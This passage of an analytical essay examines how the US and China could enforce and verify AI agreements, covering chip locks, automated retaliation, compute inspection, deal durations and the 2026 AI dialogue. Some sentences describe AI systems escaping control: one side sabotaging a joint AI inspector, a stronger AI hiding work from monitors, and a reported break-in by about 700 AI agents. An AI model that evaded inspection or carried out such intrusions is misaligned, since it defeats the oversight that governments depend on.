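**Balanced growth.** Both sides grow in proportion, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. Forethought says that this needs each side to see the other's strength, no single violation to be decisive, and both sides to care enough about the future. Suppose each side gets 0.5 of the stake per period. A cheater gets 1 per period until the other side notices, after which retaliation leaves both with 0.3. Honesty is worth 5, as before, and cheating for one period is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so neither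 side cheats. That changes if:

- a violation goes unnoticed for four periods, which makes cheating worth 5.4;
- a violation has more than about a 21% chance of giving the cheater everything for good;
- leaders value next period at less than about 0.71 of this one, as a president near the end of a term might.

Balanced growth can last a long time, but it offers no protection once one side is dominant. Its main weakness, as Forethought acknowledges, is that a country might develop the decisive technology in secret.

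Under a cautious variant, the two sides would divide only the resources that matter over the next 20 years and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which probably made it easier to sign. But if A is dominant when the term ends, A will write the next agreement. Both sides might also race to strengthen their positions as the date approaches.

Each side could commit itself to retaliating by handing the decision to an AI system that would follow through even when that side's leaders would rather give in. The Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation, is a crude precedent. Forethought thinks AI could match its response to the size of a violation.

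A device that would start a war if B's share fell too low could solve the problem that makes Fearon's declining power attack. In the worked example, A's chance of winning a war jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, after which B accepts any terms and A takes everything. If the device would start a war whenever B received less than 0.3 of the stake, A would gain nothing by offering less, because war after the shift would be worth 7 to A, the same as giving B its 0.3. Peace would then be worth up to 3.7 to B, more than the 3.0 it could get by attacking now. However, the device works only if it could still hurt A after the shift, and a truly decisive advantage would include the means to disable it.

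A could also build the terms of the deal into AI systems that would damage A if A broke the deal, much like automatic degradation. B would then have to check what those systems would do, which could be as hard as checking A's AI in the first place. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), commitments made through AI can leave no way to back out of a high-stakes mistake and can make extortion and brinkmanship easier. Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate current AI systems, and that leaders may rely on them too much in a crisis.

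The United States and China could build an impartial military force, run by AI systems, to enforce the deal against either of them. In the past, any world police strong enough to do its job would have been the most valuable prize to capture. Forethought hopes that the risk of capture would matter less if both sides designed the AI and could check its motives. That seems optimistic, since developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse the requests it should, and a mistake would give a decisive advantage to a machine that nobody controlled. The force would also have to improve as fast as each country's own AI, or one of them would outgrow it.

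Rival powers can bind themselves without an outside enforcer by merging functions until each depends on the other. This binds a power only for as long as leaving would hurt it. AI might shorten that time by helping the power rebuild whatever it had shared, and a power that held a copy of a joint model could leave with it immediately.

The table shows when each arrangement has to be working, who needs access to it, and how A, the side that becomes dominant, could escape it or make it fail.

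| Commitment | When it must be in place | Who must be able to inspect it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Any time | Nobody, since a breach would be obvious | A no longer needs others' goodwill |
| Rules in model specifications | Before A's AI can design decisive weapons, and again for every new model | B, inside A's companies and agencies | A retrains the model |
| Locks in chips | Before A has a large stock of unlocked chips | B, at chip factories and data centres | A breaks the locks or makes new chips |
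| Chips in escrow | Before A is dominant, with more added as A grows | B and the host country | A seizes the chips or can do without them |
| Active shields | Before A builds an AI-designed arsenal | B, at weapons plants and bases | A builds other weapons or deceives the shields |
| Automatic degradation | Before A can do without the assets at risk | B, inside A's most sensitive systems | A builds replacements, or a false alarm sets it off |
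| Balanced growth | While the two sides are roughly level | Each side, continuously | One side breaks away in secret |
| Automated retaliation by B | Before A can disable it | A, which has to believe the threat | A destroys it first, or it misfires |
| Joint enforcer | Before either side is stronger than the force | Both sides, including its AI | One side captures or outgrows it |
| Merger | While each side still needs the other | Both sides | A rebuilds what it shared |

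The commitments that could start now are public promises and model specifications, which are also the easiest for a dominant government to abandon. Commitments that might still bind such a government need technology that doesn't exist yet, and inspectors in places where governments keep their most valuable secrets. If chip locks take several years to develop and install, A would have to start on them before anyone knew whether it would become dominant. Fortunately, A also has the most reason to want B bound by the same locks during that period.

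Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work but more hopeful than not, partly because the two powers could combine several methods. It thinks leaders might reject the most promising methods because they seem too strange.

### Certain dominance, doubtful dominance and Mazarr's alternative

Patell and Guest conclude that it is hard to make US restraint credible to a rival that is confident the United States will become dominant and will want to trample it. Even then, they think a large policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might succeed. They are more optimistic about a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it to trample the rival.

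In the example, if B is sure that A will be dominant and that an attack would prevent it, A has to get B's estimate of the chance of trampling below 44% to remove the case for war, and below about 4% to remove the case for sabotage. The thresholds are easier to meet if B thinks there is only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that A gets it. War then isn't worthwhile for B even if a dominant A would certainly trample it, because the overall risk is 25%. To remove the case for sabotage, A only has to get B's estimate of the chance that a dominant A would trample it below about 18%, and a few imperfect measures might be enough for that. If B also expects to catch up eventually, A's promise only has to last until then.

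Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", starts from the view that no single moment will make either side dominant. It has four parts. The United States and China would reassure each other by promising not to attack each other's AI programmes and by showing restraint with new AI-enabled capabilities. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress and on who was behind any attack. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its data centres, infrastructure and society able to absorb attacks and keep working.

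He doesn't expect the promises to do much on their own, because the two countries trust each other too little. He wants each side to be able to retaliate by many means after any attack, as both sides could with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. Nothing in his plan would bind a country that had become dominant. The plan's strength is that the threatened country can protect itself without having to trust the leader's voters or inspect the leader's chips. But in the earlier example, even a country protected by its nuclear weapons could gain from sabotage, so reassurance would still matter.

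The plan depends heavily on AI progress being gradual, because dispersing data centres and hardening infrastructure take years. It also assumes the two sides stay roughly level. Mazarr asks the United States only to avoid falling decisively behind, while Anthropic wants it to have a large lead. If Washington pursued that lead and progress then sped up, China would have to rely on American promises after all.

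## Whether checking compliance will be possible in time

As the leader's odds of winning improve, there are fewer terms that both sides would accept. Engineers are still working out how one government could check what another's chips are doing, and a binding deal is possible only if they succeed while the leader still wants one.

### What each deal requires inspectors to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

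1. a country's declared models really came from the training it describes;
2. those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules;
3. known data centres do no large undeclared work;
4. the country has no hidden data centres, or scattered chips that could do the work of one.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, it will use the hidden ones, so the checks should be judged by the 20% rate.

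*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. Rules on what data centres compute go from "no" to "yes", while rules on AI-enabled weapons go only from "very limited" to "limited". Agreements to pool resources towards a shared goal are rated as already verifiable. The table applies these ratings to the deals described at the start.

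| Deal | What inspectors must check | How ready the checks are |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost nothing, though a government could leave accidents out | Ready |
| Notice of large training runs | Known data centres do only declared work, and no hidden ones exist | Not today, but yes after five years of effort |
| Limits on computing power | The same, plus the size of each run and any banned research | The same for data centres; research depends largely on informants |
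| Division of future resources | What each side owns, and whether it is building the means to take the rest | No better than the checks on data centres and weapons |
| Joint AI project | Members misuse nothing they share, and none runs a rival project in secret | Ready for the shared part only |
| Full merger | The same, plus that no member can run, copy or change the joint model alone | Nobody has a prototype of the shared lock |

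Deeper deals are not always harder to check. Members of a joint project can see much of what happens inside it because their own staff work there, and the European Coal and Steel Community handled sensitive industries this way. But the rating for pooled resources applies to what members contribute, and a secret project would use what they held back.

A merger also needs a lock that no government can open alone. For example, each government could hold a cryptographic key, and a large training run would start only if enough of them approved it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists and that basic questions remain open, such as what happens if one government stops responding. In one respect, a merger would be easier to police than a limit, because any large facility outside the joint project would break the rules whatever its purpose, as under the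 Baruch Plan.

Checking limits on computing power can be demanding. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 10,000 would take just over a day.

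Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months. Even 2,000 chips running at full capacity for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit. The draft therefore depends on finding nearly every cluster of chips, and it would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to those clusters.

Finding chips is easier with a reliable list. Suppose a country has declared 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, and has secretly moved 4,000 of them. Inspectors who tried to locate 3,000 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But this method can't detect chips that were never on the list. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure,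 but an earlier one that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite those inspections.

### How close the methods are to working

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Three are technical:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
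- sensors that measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so anyone cheating would have to defeat every layer in use.

The verification layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Chip security has a poor record. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If the security features in existing chips could not be fixed, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could work with chips already in use, but accurate monitoring might require one device for every chip.

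Harack and colleagues are more willing to estimate how long this will take. They think devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They expect a robust system within a few years if the main governments take the problem seriously, but say that AI computation will stay largely unverifiable without political will. Their estimates therefore count from when the work begins.

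Research in 2026 has advanced some of the tools for checking compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record short, time-stamped digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. If an inspector later asks about a declared job, the operator must show that the job matches the fingerprints. The inspector does not need to see the data when it is recorded. The method does not detect hidden chips, so other tools would have to do that.

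*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is one of a group of studies on whether the electricity a chip draws reveals what it is doing. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips running training hidden within declared work for customers. That is a realistic test of cheating, but a government could try harder to hide training than an experimenter does.

The layers that rely on people may get weaker as the others improve. A secret project that employs 300 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, has a 95% chance of exposure that year. If AI does most of the research and the project needs only 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. Governments could lose the checks they already have before the technical ones are ready.

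### Why the checks that reassure also expose secrets

In theory, a government can always prove its compliance with a deal by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments seldom do. Inspectors learn about more than compliance, and their government can use what they learn in a later conflict. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

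The earlier example of balanced growth can show how these requirements conflict. Honesty is worth 5 there, while a cheater gets 1 per period until the other side notices and retaliates, after which the rest is worth 3. If *m* is the chance of detection in each period, the value of cheating, *V*, satisfies

*V* = 1 + 0.9 × [3*m* + (1 − *m*)*V*].

*V* falls below 5, so that honesty pays, once *m* is above about 28%. Detection can be far from certain and still be enough.

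War at even odds is worth 3 to each side. If inspections raised the inspecting side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, war would be worth more to it than the 5 it gets from the deal, so it would do better to attack. If every 10 points of detection raise that chance by 5 points, any level of detection between 28% and 40% satisfies both sides. If every 10 points raise it by 8 points instead, even the minimum level of detection raises it by more than 20 points, and no deal is possible.

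Faster progress makes this worse. If a cheater who goes unnoticed in a period also has a 20% chance of a breakthrough that permanently wins everything, the detection rate needed rises from 28% to 52%. The 40% rate that was safe is now too low, so the deal fails even though the inspectors are as good as before and neither side has become less honest.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, deals fail because inspections leak secrets. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon that could be built quickly. This result is encouraging for AI, but it depends on inspectors being able to check a data centre's compliance without learning its other secrets.

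Historical evidence suggests that it is difficult to check compliance without exposing a country's military weaknesses. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. They could not agree on limits for air and land forces. Britain refused the necessary inspections, partly because they would have shown how weak its defences were.

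Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data centre might be protecting intelligence work or commercial secrets, and its rival could mistake the secrecy for cheating.

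American and Soviet negotiators sometimes found ways to check compliance. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites improved enough for each side to count the other's missile silos from space. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The talks had begun in 1980, so even this compromise took seven years.

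A counterpart for AI would be a sensor that reports only whether a training run followed the rules. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. Each government would submit encrypted records for the centre to test, and only the results would come out. In 2025 they still listed a realistic plan for such a centre as an open research problem. Trust in a neutral party can also fail, as it did when the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq.

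### Why AI is a hard case

Nearly every weapon is related to civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit some weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces.

Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, because the same equipment can make fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's defences, and most states accept inspections. Warships have many uses, but they are easy to recognise, so states can limit them without on-site inspections. Arms control has nearly always failed for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart, such as cyber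 weapons and modern satellites. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

This argument is persuasive for AI in use. A model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes may run on the same chips, and proving which is which could require opening both to inspection. The low ratings that Harack and colleagues give to rules on AI weapons support this. The argument is less persuasive for training the largest models, which takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity at sites that satellites can find. Deals over training are probably easier to check than deals over how governments use the trained models, at least while the most capable models still need very large amounts of computing power.

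For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is a rule of this kind. But other countries see a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank. A promise never to use a decisive advantage would be much more dangerous to rely on, because the first violation could leave other countries unable to respond.

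### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, but the United States asked for seven. The talks also stalled on other points, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

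Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the dispute to argue that no instrument can determine how much checking is enough. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a test, inspecting three at random would have a 6% chance of catching it, and inspecting seven would have a 14% chance. Each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept.

Opponents of a treaty can exploit that doubt. In the test-ban debates, critics pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and how well it would work depended on uncertain geology. Daley expects similar arguments over AI about every imaginable way to hide a training run. Some will expose real flaws, and others will come from people who want no treaty at all.

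He also argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave more doubt, which critics at home use to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Better technology can speed up this cycle, because software that detects a forbidden training run could also infer from the same data how many chips a country can mobilise and when its next model is due. It could extract more from stored records years later.

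Better monitoring can prevent a deal if it also reveals too much else. With the earlier numbers, a deal was possible as long as each point of detection raised the inspecting side's chance of winning a war by less than 0.72 points. Suppose the figure is 0.5, and a new tool doubles what inspectors detect but triples what they learn by accident. The figure rises to 0.75, and a deal is no longer possible. If the tool doubled detection without increasing accidental learning, the figure would fall to 0.25. So governments should want research that limits what monitoring reveals as much as research that makes it more sensitive.

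Daley calls this goal "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, which is far short of doing so for a whole treaty against a hostile intelligence service.

Shared technical work can begin before diplomats agree. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system has about 300 monitoring stations, although the treaty has never entered into force. If AI verification also took two decades, starting in 2027, it would be ready in 2047. Daley wants much shorter cycles of joint tests, which could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

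His argument applies when both sides want warning of each other's large training runs. He accepts that a leader who expects a small lead to last would have no reason to join.

### Whether AI could do the inspecting

A more hopeful view is that advanced AI will solve the problem of checking compliance. Rival countries could train an AI inspector together, examine it, and keep it in joint custody. It could read every record in a data centre and report only violations, which no human inspector can promise because people remember what they see. The AI inspector would not have to be perfect, since a modest chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating.

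It seems partly plausible that AI could finish the verification tools quickly. Much verification research is writing and testing code or proving that a protocol is secure, and earlier evidence suggested that AI will speed up this kind of work first. But AI research is also largely code, so the systems that could finish the tools quickly may also be the ones that start a takeoff.

Suppose verification needs 12 months of research and 24 months of manufacturing, installation and negotiation. AI that made the research ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to about 25. If the same AI made the leader's AI research ten times faster, a four-month lead would grow to 17 months' worth of progress in about six weeks. AI therefore helps verification most if it is used well before it can take over AI research, and starting with today's tools is safest.

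Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector. Engineers cannot yet tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and one side might sabotage the joint training in ways the other could not find. The leading country would be better able to do this. It would also have the best AI for hiding its own work, so the inspector would be weaker than the AI it was trying to catch. An AI inspector therefore looks most promising when the two countries are close in AI capability, which is also when they have the most to gain from a deal.

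### A slow timeline and a fast one

Two invented timelines show how these delays affect the window. In both, the two governments begin serious joint work on verification in January 2027, and checks on data centres work three years later, within the five years that Harack and colleagues allow. Country A starts with a four-month lead over country B. As in the fast-takeoff example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

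A refuses an even split once its chance of winning passes 92%. If forecasts of the race again have a standard deviation of a year, that happens when A's lead reaches about 17 months of progress at the old pace.

In the slow timeline, A has more chips and its lead grows by three months a year. In the fast timeline, the lead stays at four months until AI takes over most of A's research on 1 January 2028 and makes it ten times faster. The same happens to B four months later.

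| | Slow timeline | Fast timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Work on verification begins | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Checks on data centres work | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| A stops accepting an even split | May 2031 | Mid-February 2028 |
| Window | 16 months | None; the checks are almost 23 months late |

In the slow timeline, the window would disappear if the checks took five years to get working instead of three, or if the governments started 16 months later. In the fast timeline, even a crash programme that got the checks working within a year would leave a window of only six weeks, so the two governments would have to agree on every term beforehand.

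A favourite that refuses an even split might still accept a larger share, so a deal could be possible after these dates. But the weaker side's protection would then depend on a promise from a government about to become dominant, and the checks on compliance would already have to be in place.

Governments could also sign before the checks are ready and rely on informants and intelligence in the meantime. If A had a 63% chance of winning, it would accept an even split as long as it thought B's chance of winning by cheating was below about 32%. At a risk of 10% a year, the total would reach 27% after three years without proper checks, which A would tolerate, and 34% after four, which it would not. Signing early therefore suits the slow timeline. In the fast one, the treaty would be hardest to maintain after one year, when A could break away within weeks.

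### What would lengthen the window

For each month earlier that governments start work on verification, the slow window grows by a month. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for verification tools. Governments could use these tools to check smaller promises even if nobody ever signs a deep treaty. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing the military sites. This is cheap, and any government could do it alone.

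**Pauses.** Suppose A and B agreed in the fast timeline to keep AI from taking over their research for two years. The date of A's refusal would move to mid-February 2030, six weeks after the checks became ready. Scher and colleagues think a US-Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up, so a longer pause would need other countries to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by the United States alone would therefore bring the two sides level and widen the range of possible deals, but the US government shows no sign of wanting to give up its lead.

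If A secretly broke a pause, it could reach a 17-month lead in about six weeks, so inspectors would have to notice and respond sooner than that. Daley similarly argues that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model. A pause would be easiest to verify if large data centres shut down, because an idle building uses little electricity, but that would also be the most expensive kind of pause. If the data centres kept serving customers, a government could hide training among the permitted work.

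In a slow takeoff, the window would never close if B had parity with A in computing power and the lead stayed at four months. Parity helps less in a fast takeoff, because a four-month lead still grows to 40 months' worth of progress before B speeds up. The lead would have to be under about seven weeks for the gap to stay below 17 months. American export controls on chips work against parity and so shorten the time available to check a deal.

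A cap on the number or total power of large data centres would need little checking, much like the interwar limits on warships. The sites are hard to hide and slow to build, so each country could do much of the counting by satellite without sending inspectors. The cap would slow the growth of a lead that came from having more chips, but it would not stop algorithms from improving. Harack and colleagues also deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss. The more developers do this, the less useful a count of large sites would be, so the cap would be most useful in the next few years, while large sites still matter.

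## Whether small early agreements grow or unravel

Rivals could agree on a cap on large data centres and check it within a few years, though it would not settle which country dominates AI. Some people expect modest promises like this to lead to deeper ones. Others expect a partial or temporary deal to fall apart, because each side will use the time to get stronger before the next negotiation.

### Why modest deals might add up

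Small early agreements might grow because rivalry is expensive. Each government spends on weapons, spies and a rushed AI programme largely because the other does, so both would save money and worry less if they ruled out force. Once they have removed one threat, the rest of the rivalry looks more wasteful. If some settlement suits both, they should also prefer to make it permanent rather than leave the balance of power open to challenge. On this view, the two governments don't need to settle everything at once, and more agreements could follow quickly once the first few have worked.

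AI might help small early agreements grow. As armed forces and economies come to rely on AI systems, leaders will get used to trusting them with important decisions. The same systems could draft the next agreement and explain to a leader why it is better than the alternative. The American states did something comparable without AI when they gave a federal government control of force, although they had recently fought a war on the same side.

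However, the states created an enforcer, and most small deals don't make one more likely. For agreements to grow, each has to produce something the next can use, such as a reliable list of chips or inspectors who are familiar with the other side's data centres. Rising stakes don't reliably help either, since a government that fears losing everything may bargain harder or attack.

A small deal can make a larger one less attractive. In the earlier race for 10,000 units, suppose A and B agree to split a tenth of the total, which gives each of them 500 units, and race for the rest. At even odds, each values this as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split of everything. Both would gain a lot from the small deal and would gain again by extending it to an even split, but the second gain would be smaller than if they had moved there directly from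 no deal.

If A is an 80% favourite, though, the small deal is worth about 5,270 units to it, so A would turn down an even split of everything, which it would have accepted without the small deal. A would still agree to a full division on better terms, since B would settle for about 900 units, but the surplus has fallen from 8,400 units to 3,800. Small deals therefore grow most easily while neither side is clearly ahead.

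### Why a deal with an end date might unravel

Suppose A and B agree to limit their AI programmes for exactly five years. As in the earlier example of balanced growth, each gets 0.5 of the stake per year while both keep the deal, and a side that cheats alone gets 1 for that year. Open rivalry then leaves each with 0.3 a year. Both governments expect the same rivalry once the deal expires. They can work out what will happen by starting at the end:

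1. In year five, rivalry is coming next year whatever they do, so neither loses anything later by cheating. Both cheat.
2. In year four, each expects the other to cheat next year anyway, so keeping the deal now buys no goodwill. Both cheat.
3. The same reasoning applies to years three, two and one, so the deal fails on the first day.

A 30-year deal would unravel in the same way. A deal with no fixed end can be more stable, even if it is likely to be shorter. If a deal has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it will last five years on average. Keeping it is worth just over 3.7 to each side, slightly more than the 3.7 from cheating, because neither side knows which year will be the last, so cheating always puts future cooperation at risk.

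Real governments probably don't reason backwards through 30 years, and they are rarely certain that a deal will end on schedule. If each thinks good behaviour has more than about a 28% chance of leading to a permanent renewal, each does better by keeping the deal, even in the last year.

But the chance of renewal gives both sides a reason to race, because the new terms will probably reflect who is stronger by then. Suppose the renewed shares match each side's chance of winning a war, and a year of extra military and AI investment costs 0.35 and raises that chance by 5 percentage points. A permanent deal is worth 10 in total, so those 5 points are worth 0.5 at renewal, or 0.45 when discounted back a year. Each side gains by investing whether or not the other does. If both invest, the shares don't change and each side is 0.35 worse off.

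Investing earlier is less attractive because the reward is further away. An investment made three years before renewal is worth 0.36, just above its cost, while one made four years before is worth 0.33, which is below it. So the powers would race only in the last three years of the deal, and a longer deal would add more years without a race.

This holds only if an early edge is worth no more than a late one, but a lead in AI may compound. If an edge grows by more than about 11% a year, its growth outweighs the delay in collecting the reward, and it is best to start racing on the first day. A long fixed term could therefore calm a race in warships but not one in AI.

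Another agreement between the United States and China, the trade truce they reached in South Korea in October 2025, runs out on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia reports that Washington accuses Beijing of breaking a promise to ease supplies of rare earths, and has warned American companies about the risks of new Chinese regulations. Beijing accuses Washington of double standards. In November, after Washington tightened its limits on chips again, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

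Both governments seem to be building up leverage before the deadline, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weak, because the new chip limits also came out of a quarrel inside the Trump administration. The two sides have extended the truce once, so an end date need not make it collapse if both expect to renew.

### A review date instead of an end date

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows how a time limit can help. Twelve countries signed it, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and seven of them had claimed territory in Antarctica. The treaty banned military bases and let the main parties inspect one another's stations. Article XII allowed any of those parties to call a review conference after the treaty had been in force for 30 years, and it let countries leave if changes agreed at the conference failed to take effect.

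A government that disliked open-ended commitments could sign in 1959 knowing that it would have a chance to reopen the terms after 30 years. When that time came in 1991, no country called a conference to do so. That year the parties went further and signed a protocol that banned mining.

The clause keeps the Antarctic Treaty in force unless somebody acts, so there is no last year for countries to reason backward from. Article IV dealt with the race for better terms by providing that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its territorial claim. Countries went on building research stations, probably in part to keep a foothold, but the stations gave them no legal advantage.

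An AI treaty could copy both features. It could continue by default after a review and fix today's shares as the starting point for any new negotiation, however much either side had built in the meantime. But Antarctica was an easier case, because it held little that any country urgently wanted and no signatory could expect to be able to dictate terms after waiting 30 years. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the agreed starting point unless one of the enforcement devices described earlier still bound it.

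### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

According to Forethought, many people think lasting agreements should wait until we have learned much more about the world after an intelligence explosion and reflected at length on what we value. Officials today don't know which resources AI will make valuable, or whether AI systems will have interests that matter morally. Two governments that divided the future between them would also be deciding for every country left out of the talks. And if the AI systems enforcing the deal were loyal to particular leaders, the deal could keep those leaders in power indefinitely.

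This is a strong objection to permanently dividing all future resources, but it has little force against an incident channel, which either government can drop. It also doesn't account for the risk that, if nobody signs, the winner of a race could make the same decisions alone, with no more reflection and nobody able to object. Forethought doesn't claim to know which early deals are worth making, but guesses that sharing resources between major powers is the most promising kind and also the hardest to achieve.

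Capping how much of the future an early deal divides could make it less dangerous. On the numbers above, sharing only a tenth gives each side far more security than racing for everything, so a capped deal keeps most of the protection. However, the remaining nine-tenths would go to whoever won the race. To save some of that for later reflection, the two sides would also have to agree to leave some resources alone for a time, and somebody would have to check that they did.

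A voiding clause would cancel the deal if a stated event occurred, such as a third country overtaking both signatories. Somebody has to judge whether the event has happened. For private contracts, Forethought suggests an AI arbitrator that both parties trust. Between states, the stronger side could declare the deal void. Even if both sides apply the clause honestly, it makes the deal more likely to end. In the example above, a deal with no end date stops being worth keeping if its chance of surviving each year falls below about 79%, so a clause likely to cancel the deal more than about once in five years would make it not worth keeping from the start.

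Governments could also start with a narrow deal and widen it in stages. They might announce large training runs for two years before capping them, which would let both sides learn whether the announcements were honest. But by the next stage, the leader may have pulled further ahead and want better terms. It seems safer to write the later stages into the first treaty and have them take effect unless both sides object, because if each stage needs a new signature, either side can stop the process by doing nothing.

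### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). A White House fact sheet then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents but didn't define an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

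China's looser account of the talks, reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), said Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse. The fact sheet also claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times still described Xi as talking about "artificial intelligence" in its report on their next meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

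Neither the United States nor China agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios was ruling out the growth that supporters of small agreements hope for, at least growth into shared institutions.

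Experts disagree about what the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack would seem to fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

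Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. Beijing also seems unlikely to share what it knew. The podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, from the consultancy Trivium China, suggests that China might become secretive after a major security incident, as it did over COVID-19. An American president might be just as reluctant to admit that a company's model had attacked a Chinese hospital.

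Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. This matches the earlier case of a small lead and a slow takeoff, in which each side hopes to do better by continuing. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help the governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The limit he describes applies to the current relationship, which could change after an accident that frightened both governments.

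### What came of the November round

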